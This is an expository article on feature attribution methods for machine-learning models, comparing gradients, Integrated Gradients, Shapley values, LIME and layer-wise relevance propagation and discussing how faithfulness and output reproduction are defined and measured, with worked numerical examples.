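# Determinism and Faithfulness as Tests of Feature Attribution Methods

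## What a feature attribution is and what it explains

A feature attribution divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the features of the input, giving each feature a signed number. Features can be a patient's age and symptoms, the words of a message, or the pixels of an image. A positive number means that the feature raised the output, a negative number that it lowered the output, and a number near zero that it made little difference. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu for a patient. The attribution lists sneezing and headache in favour of the prediction and the absence of fatigue against it, so a doctor can judge whether the prediction rests on sensible grounds.

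Such an explanation is local, meaning that it applies only to this patient. A feature that matters a great deal across a whole dataset may hardly matter in a given case, and vice versa. An attribution also explains the model's output, not causes in the world. In the flu example, the features that moved the output may have little to do with what made the patient ill.

Researchers have used attributions to debug models, to study how the structure of molecules relates to their activity, and to reduce the reliance of COVID-19 detectors on spurious shortcuts. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) list these uses in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* and raise the concern that the numbers may not reflect what the features contributed. There is some reason for this concern, since different methods often give different answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey,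 2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

### Dividing one prediction

A linear model's output is easy to divide among its features. If the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, each feature adds its coefficient times its value, and b is left over. People who build linear models routinely inspect these products when a prediction looks wrong. A neural network has no fixed coefficient for each feature, and the effect of one feature usually depends on the values of the others, so its output can be divided in several defensible ways.

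Let f be the model, a function that takes d features and returns a single number. The explained point x, which some authors call the base instance, is the input whose prediction needs explaining. The baseline x' is a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify the baseline by arguing that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. They suggest a black image as the baseline for an image classifier, and a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation for a text model. Other common choices are the average input, a blurred copy of the image, or a set of training examples over which the method averages.

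A masked input is the explained point with some of its features replaced by baseline values. A list z of ones and zeros records which features stay (1) and which give way to the baseline (0), so that d features allow 2ᵈ masked inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use these masks to define an additive explanation:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d

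Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and φ₀ is the constant term, which belongs to no feature. When every z is 1, the formula adds the constant to all the contributions, and the total is the explanation's own prediction at the explained point. Lundberg and Lee showed that six methods then in use share this form, although their inventors had arrived at them by quite different routes. (In their notation x' means the mask, not the baseline.)

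The running example is a network small enough to work by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its argument if it is positive and zero otherwise. The point being explained is (2, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). Two features give four masked inputs.

| Features kept | Masked input | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
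| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂ only | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The two middle rows are 0 for different reasons. With only x₁ kept, both units are active and their effects cancel, whereas with only x₂ kept, neither unit is active. More importantly, no additive explanation can match all four outputs. Matching the first row requires a constant term of 0, and matching the second and third rows then requires both contributions to be 0, so the total for the last row would be 0 instead of 3. Neither feature produces any output without the other, so a method that divides the 3 between them has to add its own rule for the split.

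### The standard methods

The simplest candidate is the gradient, the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at the explained point. It measures how fast the output changes as feature i changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every feature. The gradient needs no baseline, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, count as a limitation because the gradient describes the function only at the exact input and ignores how the output reached its value. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though x is the only feature that could have raised the output.

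Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature, xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ, just as a linear model multiplies each coefficient by the value of its feature. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this implicitly uses a baseline of zeros. The flat stretch in the previous example still gets an attribution of 0. The attribution can also jump suddenly. For a single ReLU unit that subtracts 10 from its input, the attribution to x is 0 just below x = 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output barely changes.

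Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat stretches by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the explained point. The method follows the straight line between the two, averages the derivative for feature i along it, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα

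In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. The inventors found that 20 to 300 points were enough for most networks, and *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on tabular data, used 50. The contributions add up to f(x) − f(x'), apart from approximation error.

The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns one half to each feature. From the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ changes between the baseline and the point. Each result is correct for the baseline the user chose.

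Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. To apply them to a model, start at the baseline, switch the features to their explained values one at a time, and record how much the output changes when feature i arrives. That change depends on which features arrived earlier, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orderings. Orderings in which the same set S of features precedes i produce the same change, and grouping them gives

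φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output on the masked input that keeps S. An exact calculation needs all 2ᵈ masked inputs. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

Lundberg and Lee built the SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) family of methods on this idea. Its versions usually average the absent features over a background set of inputs instead of using one baseline; *AGOP-IxG* used 200 training examples as the background set. The general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of masks and fits the additive form to the outputs by weighted regression. Lundberg and Lee chose the weights so that a fit to all the masks would return the exact Shapley values. Some model structures allow shortcuts. The SHAP library's documentation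 describes one of them, Tree SHAP, as an exact method for ensembles of decision trees.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, builds a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the original near the explained point x. For text and images, it draws random masks that delete some of the words or grey out some patches of the picture; for tabular data, it draws replacement values. It then runs the original model on each altered input and gives more weight to inputs closer to x, according to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, usually with a cap on the number of features, and the fitted coefficients are the attribution. *AGOP-IxG* used 1,000 samples per explanation. LIME works for any model because it needs only inputs and outputs, but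 the fitted model is not constrained to agree with the original at x itself.

The most direct method is to remove one feature at a time, so that φᵢ is f(x) minus the output when feature i alone is set to its baseline value. For images this is called occlusion, because the experimenter covers one part of the picture and watches the score. It takes one run of the model per feature, plus one for the original input. Shrikumar and colleagues describe how the method fails when two features are both present and either would be enough to produce the full output. Removing one of them changes nothing, so both get an attribution of 0. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats this method as the simplest in a class of 26 that includes SHAP and LIME. The methods differ in how they remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour they study, and how they condense the results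 into one score per feature.

LIME and Kernel SHAP ordinarily draw random samples, as do estimates of Shapley values from a random selection of orderings. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, complain that because of this sampling, LIME and SHAP explanations can vary significantly with the random seed. The gradient, gradient × input and the removal of single features involve no random draw. The same is true of Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline and number of steps, and of exact Shapley values with a fixed background set.

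### Scores and probabilities

All of these methods divide a single number, which for a classifier can be either a logit or a probability. A logit is the raw score the network computes for a class, and a final step converts these scores into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey define f as the logit of one class. Ribeiro and colleagues define it as the probability of one class and explain each class separately. Barua and colleagues report contributions on both scales. In the SHAP library, the default depends on the model. For a two-class XGBoost model it is the log-odds, which is another name for the logit, so users who add up the contributions must convert the total before comparing it with the predicted probability.

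The conversion from logits to probabilities is not linear, so two correct attributions of the same prediction, one on each scale, can give the features different shares. Suppose the output of the running example is the logit of a two-class model. The baseline output of 0 then corresponds to a probability of 0.50, and the output of 3 to about 0.95. Adding 1 to the logit raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the logit starts at 0, but only from 0.88 to 0.95 if it starts at 2.

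### What a user needs from an attribution

Debugging illustrates fairly well why feature attributions matter. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The obvious fix is to remove the message headers and retrain the classifier.

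Whether a developer should act on such an explanation depends on whether it reproduces the classifier's output, whether it stays the same when the method is run again, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the classifier behaves on this message. If the constant term and the contributions add up to something far from the classifier's output, part of the prediction is not attributed to any word, and the header words may account for less than they seem to. If a second run on the same message produces a different list of words, the developer does not know which list to act on. If the explanation is unfaithful and the classifier makes little use of "Posting", deleting the headers will leave the real fault in place.

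In the newsgroup case, the word counts gave the explanation some independent support. Sundararajan and colleagues found similar support with a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Integrated Gradients assigned identical contributions to atoms with different neighbours, and an inspection of the network's architecture revealed a flaw that made it treat those atoms alike. But they warn that it is hard to tell a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method. *Feature salience* (2026) applied several attribution methods to image classifiers from three training settings, in which a watermark was correlated with the class, balanced across the classes, or absent. It concludes that the explanations are driven by how salient a feature is, not by how informative it is for the task. A developer who sees a watermark highlighted in an attribution map therefore has to work out whether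 the classifier relies on the watermark or the method favours whatever stands out in the image.

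## What it means to be faithful to one prediction

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) had set a more demanding standard, that a faithful explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction. But it also points out that there is no standard account of what a model's reasoning process is, or of how to compare two of them. Behaviour is easier to check because anyone who can run the model can change the input and see what happens to the output, as most of the tests in use do.

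Neither definition includes what people find convincing, whether the prediction is correct, or how the world works, though all three are easy to confuse with faithfulness.

### Plausibility, accuracy and truth about the data

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful. Their earlier paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it shows how the model actually reached its prediction.

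Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of the test. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to comparing explanations with the words that people think should matter. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models by DeYoung and colleagues, includes passages that human annotators marked as supporting the right answer. Agreement with those marks is evidence of plausibility. *ERASER* also introduced two scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which do bear on faithfulness because they use only the model's outputs.

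Measuring how well people perform with the explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output.

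An explanation can be faithful whether or not the prediction is correct, and developers often need explanations of wrong predictions most. If the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", a faithful explanation has to list "Posting", even if it looks absurd.

Faithfulness to a model is also different from accuracy about the data, as Eshbaugh (2025) showed in *Faithful to What?* using surrogates for neural networks. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions instead of the costs. This surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, accounting for 92% of the variance in the network's output. In predicting the costs themselves, the network reached an R² of 0.87, an ordinary linear regression 0.78, and the surrogate only 0.67. The surrogate therefore kept none of the network's advantage over linear regression,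 despite closely matching its predictions.

A second experiment, on Californian housing data, further distinguished a surrogate's agreement with the network from its agreement with the data. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income distribution. The surrogate matched the network about equally well there and in the top 10% (an R² of roughly 0.65 in both), but it predicted the housing data worse than the network in the middle range and better than the network at the top. These surrogates are global, each a single linear formula for a whole dataset, so the figures are little evidence of how well LIME does around one input. But for LIME too, a score that compares an explanation with a model cannot show that the model has learned anything true about insurance costs.

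Close agreement with the model's outputs does not guarantee faithfulness either. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) describes a credit model that gives everyone from one ethnic group a low score, in a population where most members of that group have low incomes. A surrogate that uses only income may match this model's outputs well, and its user would wrongly conclude that ethnicity plays no part. Someone has to change the ethnicity, keep the income the same and run the model again to find the error.

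### Turning the definition into a number

The main formal versions of faithfulness all involve this kind of change to the input. They also measure faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes-or-no property, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. They argue that because an explanation simplifies the model, it will always fail to match the model on some inputs, and one such counterexample is enough to refute a claim of strict faithfulness. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

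Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a forecast of how the output will change. Let I be a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the evaluator chooses. The infidelity of an attribution φ is

INFD(φ) = E[ (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]

where φ·I multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature and adds up the results. The formula takes the average squared gap between the forecast and the change that actually occurs, so lower is better. The scores here are rates per unit of change. A contribution from Integrated Gradients, which already includes the distance from the baseline, has to be divided by that distance first.

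The choice of I matters a great deal. Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods are each optimal for some choice:

- If the only change is the full step from x to the baseline, any attribution whose contributions add up to f(x) − f(x') has zero infidelity. Integrated Gradients qualifies, but so does any other division of the same total.
- If each change sets one feature to zero, the best attribution is the removal of single features.
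- If the changes set random groups of features to zero, with suitable weights on the size of the group, the best attribution is the Shapley value.
- If each change is a vanishingly small step in one feature, the best attribution is the gradient.

A comparison of methods by infidelity is therefore partly a report on the evaluator's choice of perturbation.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, ask for less. They take groups S of a fixed number of features, set each group to its baseline values, and compute

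corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S, f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) )

across the groups. On this reading, the attribution says only that groups with larger totals produce larger drops in the output. Doubling every score leaves the correlation as it was, and so does adding 5 to every score, since all the groups are the same size. An attribution can therefore get a perfect correlation while its contributions add up to something nowhere near the output. Bhatt and colleagues estimate the correlation from a random sample of groups, and they warn that the estimate may not be accurate.

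Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a rationale, a set R of features that an explanation picks out as important. With f as the probability of the predicted class,

SUFF(R) = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

COMP(R) = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

A low sufficiency score is evidence that the features in R are enough to produce the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score is evidence that the prediction depends on them. A rationale can do perfectly on the first measure and fail the second completely. For example, if either of two words would be enough to produce the full output, a rationale that contains only one of them has a perfect sufficiency score of 0, but its comprehensiveness score is also 0, which is no evidence that the prediction depends on that word.

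To score an attribution this way, evaluators usually take its k highest-ranked features as R, so the attribution scores matter only for how they rank the features. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of such measures, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) associate sufficiency with important features missing from the explanation and comprehensiveness with unimportant features included in it. This works only if the length of the rationale is fixed. A rationale that includes every feature gets a perfect sufficiency score, and if each feature supports the prediction, it also gets the highest possible comprehensiveness score.

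### Small changes and the gradient

Potyka and colleagues' version concerns only small changes. They require the scores s to satisfy

f(x + h) = f(x) + s·h + e(h), where e(h)/‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0

so that the scores forecast the effect of any small step h, with an error e(h) that shrinks faster than the step itself. Without the condition on the error, the requirement would be empty. For a continuous model, the change in the output and the forecast both go to zero as h does, whatever the scores are.

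With the condition, only the gradient passes. Suppose that two lists of scores, s and t, both satisfy the formula, and that only feature i changes, by an amount h. Both formulas must give the same output, so h(sᵢ − tᵢ) equals the difference between their error terms. After dividing by h, the error terms go to zero as h does, but sᵢ − tᵢ does not depend on h, so it must be zero. The gradient satisfies the formula by the definition of a derivative, so it is the only list that does. The result covers differentiable models with continuous features. A ReLU network can fail to be differentiable only where the input to some ReLU unit is exactly zero.

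A weaker version concerns only signs. If a feature has a positive score, raising it slightly must raise the output and lowering it slightly must lower the output, with the reverse for a negative score. The gradient satisfies this version too, and other methods can if their signs never contradict the gradient's. But the guarantee usually holds only near the input being explained. For example, if a model predicts high health risks for both underweight and overweight patients, the effect of weight changes direction somewhere in between, so no single sign is right for every patient.

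Potyka and colleagues conclude that the gradient should be the method of choice for models of this kind. They used each method to explain logistic regression models on three datasets, then compared its ranking of the features with the ranking of the model's own weights. The average rank correlation was 1.000 for the gradient on every dataset, between 0.976 and 1.000 for LIME, and between −0.073 and 0.272 for Kernel SHAP.

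The experiment shows that SHAP values are not slopes, but it does not show that they misstate each feature's share of the output's difference from the background. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the background average, so a feature with a large weight and an average value correctly gets a Shapley value near zero. Conversely, where the output has levelled off, a gradient of 0 passes Potyka and colleagues' test perfectly but does not explain how the output reached that level.

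### How the criteria come to disagree

Shanklin and colleagues set out to explain why tests of the same property produce different results. They described each criterion by three choices: which other inputs to compare with x, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments into one score. They rewrote eight published criteria in this form, including the four below.

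| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x after random changes | forecast close to the actual change | mean |
| Correlation | x with groups of features at baseline | larger totals go with larger drops | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | x without the named features | large drop in the output | one comparison |
| Sufficiency | x with only the named features | small drop in the output | one comparison |

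The other four are variations on the same ideas. One adds noise to the top-ranked features and counts in the explanation's favour any change in the output, up or down. Another starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the class score recovers.

Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the other two. Their example has four features, all present at the explained point, where the model's score is 20. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12, and removing features 2, 3 and 4 lowers it by 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They compare three attributions, measuring infidelity on single removals and taking each attribution's top two features as its rationale.

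| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different attribution first. A is perfect on infidelity because it lists exactly how the score changes when one feature is removed. But A has the worst sufficiency, because features 1 and 2 on their own produce a score of only 1 out of 20. Feature 1 has a large effect on the score when the other features are present but very little without them. B does better than C on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. The criteria can disagree like this even when the model isn't erratic, since adding a feature never lowers the score in this example.

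Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreement arises because researchers fill in a shared but incomplete concept of faithfulness in different ways, rather than because they hold rival concepts or measure the same quantity with different amounts of error. A list of scores can be judged for accuracy only once we specify what the scores are meant to show. They could be a forecast of changes, a ranking, or a way of picking out a few features that matter. Better measurement will not settle the disagreement, because the three criteria in the example already give the correct numbers.

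This seems right for the criteria they examined, but their selection favours the conclusion. The scheme includes only criteria that judge an explanation by the model's outputs on chosen inputs. Someone who follows Jacovi and Goldberg and wants an account of the reasoning inside the model has a rival concept of faithfulness, which the scheme leaves out. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), takes this second view. It treats the available tests as proxies for a process that nobody can observe directly, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

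### Telling people why they were refused credit

The choice of criterion has practical consequences when a lender uses a model to refuse credit. In the United States, the lender must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rules, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Shanklin and colleagues read this as a legal requirement of faithfulness. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications.

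Shanklin and colleagues take as their case study a procedure that Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and takes the log-odds of default as the model's output. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this always selects the notice that scores highest on a version of the correlation criterion. The procedure therefore has a test of faithfulness built in, which the purpose of the notices may or may not justify.

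They think the notice's purpose gives some guidance on choosing the reference profile. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with someone who only just qualified. One of the official interpretation's example methods uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, although their illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

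Factors that act together are harder to deal with. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization (the share of available credit already in use) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilization would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the utilization figure was a clerical error, the applicant has no reason to check it.

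Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it has the same weakness as occlusion. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that handles both cases. In the first case, the Shapley notice is a faithful account of the factors' shares but a poor guide to what the applicant should look at, so a lender has to decide whether a "principal reason" means a factor with a large share or one the applicant should look at.

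### Interventions that the training covered

Removing features can also produce inputs unlike anything the model has seen. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this concern into their definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a family of interventions, such as replacing a word with a mask, and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

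- Agreement: the change that the attribution predicts for an intervention differs from the change in the model's output by at most ξ.
- Validity: the interventions belong to a family that the model's training covered.

Agreement resembles infidelity but limits the errors instead of averaging them. Validity is a new requirement, and it matters because an evaluator may replace a word with a vector of zeros when the model was never trained on such inputs. The output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because the model used the word. Madsen and colleagues fault SHAP and occlusion, as normally used, on validity. They fault gradients on agreement, because users typically want to know the effect of removing a feature or changing it substantially.

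The definition that Madsen and colleagues propose suits the language model built by their company, Guide Labs. That model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing masked words, so its training data includes masked inputs. Most other models would fail on validity, however good the attribution was. In a linear model, for example, multiplying a feature's weight by its value gives the exact effect of setting that feature to zero. But if the training data contained no inputs with features set to zero, the attribution is unfaithful under this definition. Validity is better understood as a condition for a removal experiment to provide good evidence than as part of what faithfulness means.

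### Agreement at the explained point

All of these criteria involve the model's output on at least one input other than x, such as a masked input, a nearby point or an approved applicant. Even the rule that contributions must add up to f(x) − f(x') involves the baseline x'. Output reproduction, the condition that the explanation's prediction at x equals f(x), involves only x. Subhash and colleagues list it among the measures that compare the values of two functions, separately from those that test feature attributions by changing the input. Yeh and colleagues also distinguish between capturing the model's output and capturing differences in it. Saying that a feature raised the output means that the output would have been lower without it, and knowing f(x) alone is not enough to check that. Agreement at x is therefore a different kind of requirement from faithfulness, because it constrains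 the total of an additive explanation but not how that total is divided among the features.

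## When an explanation reproduces the model's output

An additive explanation reproduces the model's output if its constant term and its contributions add up to the output at the explained point:

φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x)

The residual is the amount by which the sum misses:

r = f(x) − (φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d)

A positive residual means that the explanation adds up to less than the model's output, and a negative residual means that it adds up to more.

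Sundararajan and colleagues call the condition a sanity check that a method's accounting is reasonably comprehensive. They think it is clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums. If an insurer says that one feature raised a reference premium of $600 by $80 and another lowered it by $30, the customer will expect a bill of $650.

### The names of the condition

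Several groups of researchers arrived at this condition separately, so it has at least five names. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) treat three of them (completeness, summation-to-delta and efficiency) as the same property. But the constant term differs from name to name, and anyone adding up an attribution needs to know which one applies.

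Two of the names belong to methods that work backwards through a network. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output and divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, one layer at a time. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, divides up the amount by which the output differs from the output at a reference input.

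| Name | Method | Contributions add up to | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Shapley values | v(all features) − v(no features) | v(no features) |
| Local accuracy | SHAP | f(x) − average output | average output |
| Completeness | Integrated Gradients | f(x) − f(x') | f(x') |
| Summation-to-delta | DeepLIFT | f(x) − f(x') | f(x') |
| Conservation | LRP | f(x) | 0 |

Game theorists usually set the value of an empty group to zero, so their statement of efficiency has no constant term. Here the constant φ₀ is the model's output at the baseline, which is rarely zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline with a score near zero so users can ignore the constant and read the contributions as shares of the output itself.

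Conservation is a stronger requirement than completeness because the total has to stay the same at every layer. Sarpong and Commey point out that conservation implies completeness, but a method can satisfy completeness without passing anything from layer to layer.

Terminology varies between papers. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives "additivity" as the game-theoretic name for local accuracy. Sarpong and Commey use "additivity" for a different axiom, under which the attribution for a sum of two games is the sum of their attributions. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (2025), Islam, Weber and colleagues use "conservation" to mean keeping a model's output on its original scale. They treat local accuracy as how closely an explanation matches the output, whereas Lundberg and Lee define it as an equation that must hold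 exactly.

### Why Shapley values and Integrated Gradients add up

A Shapley value averages the change in the output when a feature arrives, over all possible orderings of the features. If three features arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, the changes are

v({1}) − v(∅)
v({1, 2}) − v({1})
v({1, 2, 3}) − v({1, 2})

When we add these differences, each intermediate output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves v({1, 2, 3}) − v(∅), the output at the explained point minus the baseline output. Every ordering gives this total, so the average over orderings does too.

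In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the output stays at 0 until both features have moved from the baseline (0, 0) to the explained point (2, 1). Whichever feature moves second therefore adds the full output of 3, and the Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5).

A single ordering would be enough to pass the test. Saabas values, which come from an earlier method for decision trees, always add up to the difference between the output and the average output, even though they are not averaged over all orderings. *Explainable AI for Trees* shows that these values can go wrong, because making a tree depend more on one feature can lower that feature's Saabas value.

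For Integrated Gradients, let h(α) = f(x' + α(x − x')) be the output as the input moves along the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the explained point (α = 1). By the chain rule,

h'(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where the derivatives are those at the current point on the line. Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the Integrated Gradients contributions. Integrating the left-hand side gives h(1) − h(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and this equals f(x) − f(x'). The argument works for any smooth path between the two points, but different paths can divide the same total differently.

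The proof needs a continuous output. It still holds for a ReLU network, whose output has kinks, because the argument applies to each stretch between kinks and the stretches join up. But a decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is 0 wherever it exists, and the contributions would total 0 however much the output changed.

In the running example, the line consists of the points (2α, α). The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is inactive until α = 1/3 and active after that, while the other unit is active along the whole line.

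| Stretch of the line | Change in x₁ | ∂f/∂x₁ | Change in x₂ | ∂f/∂x₂ | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to 1/3 | 2/3 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 | (−2/3, 1/3) |
| α from 1/3 to 1 | 4/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 3 | (4/3, 2) |
| Whole line | 2 | | 1 | | (2/3, 7/3) |

Integrated Gradients gives x₂ three and a half times as much as x₁, while the Shapley values are equal. Each method's attributions add up to 3. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar case, the function min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value assigns one half to each feature. They write that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

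### What biases do to layer-wise rules

LRP's basic rule divides a unit's relevance, its share of the output, in proportion to what each lower unit adds to its input. If unit i adds zᵢⱼ to the input of unit j, and the total input is zⱼ, then i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

If the amounts zᵢⱼ make up the whole of zⱼ, the fractions add up to 1 and nothing is lost. This is the case for which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) states the conservation property: a network without biases. Where unit j has a bias bⱼ, Bach and colleagues give the total it passes down as

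Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) describe the bias as an extra unit that is always on. It receives its share of relevance like any other unit, but the share stays there because the bias has no units below it to pass relevance to.

The running example shows that the effect can be large. The first unit contributes 4 to the output of 3 and the second contributes −1, so their relevances are 4 and −1. The first unit's input is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, where the −1 is the bias. It passes 4 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, for a total of 6, which exceeds its relevance of 4 because a negative bias increases the relevance passed down. The second unit passes −2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The final attribution is (2, 3), which adds up to 5 and leaves a residual of 3 − 5 = −2.

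That −2 is the bias's share. Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing this share among the inputs if necessary. An equal split changes the attribution to (1, 2), which adds up to 3. Another option is to keep (2, 3) and report −2 as the constant term, much like the constant term in an exact formula read from a network's weights.

Relevance also leaks through the stabiliser ε, a small number that users add to the size of the denominator because relevances can become very large when zⱼ is close to zero. For a unit with no bias and a total input of 2, about 5% of the relevance disappears when ε = 0.1, and nearly all of it disappears when ε is very large.

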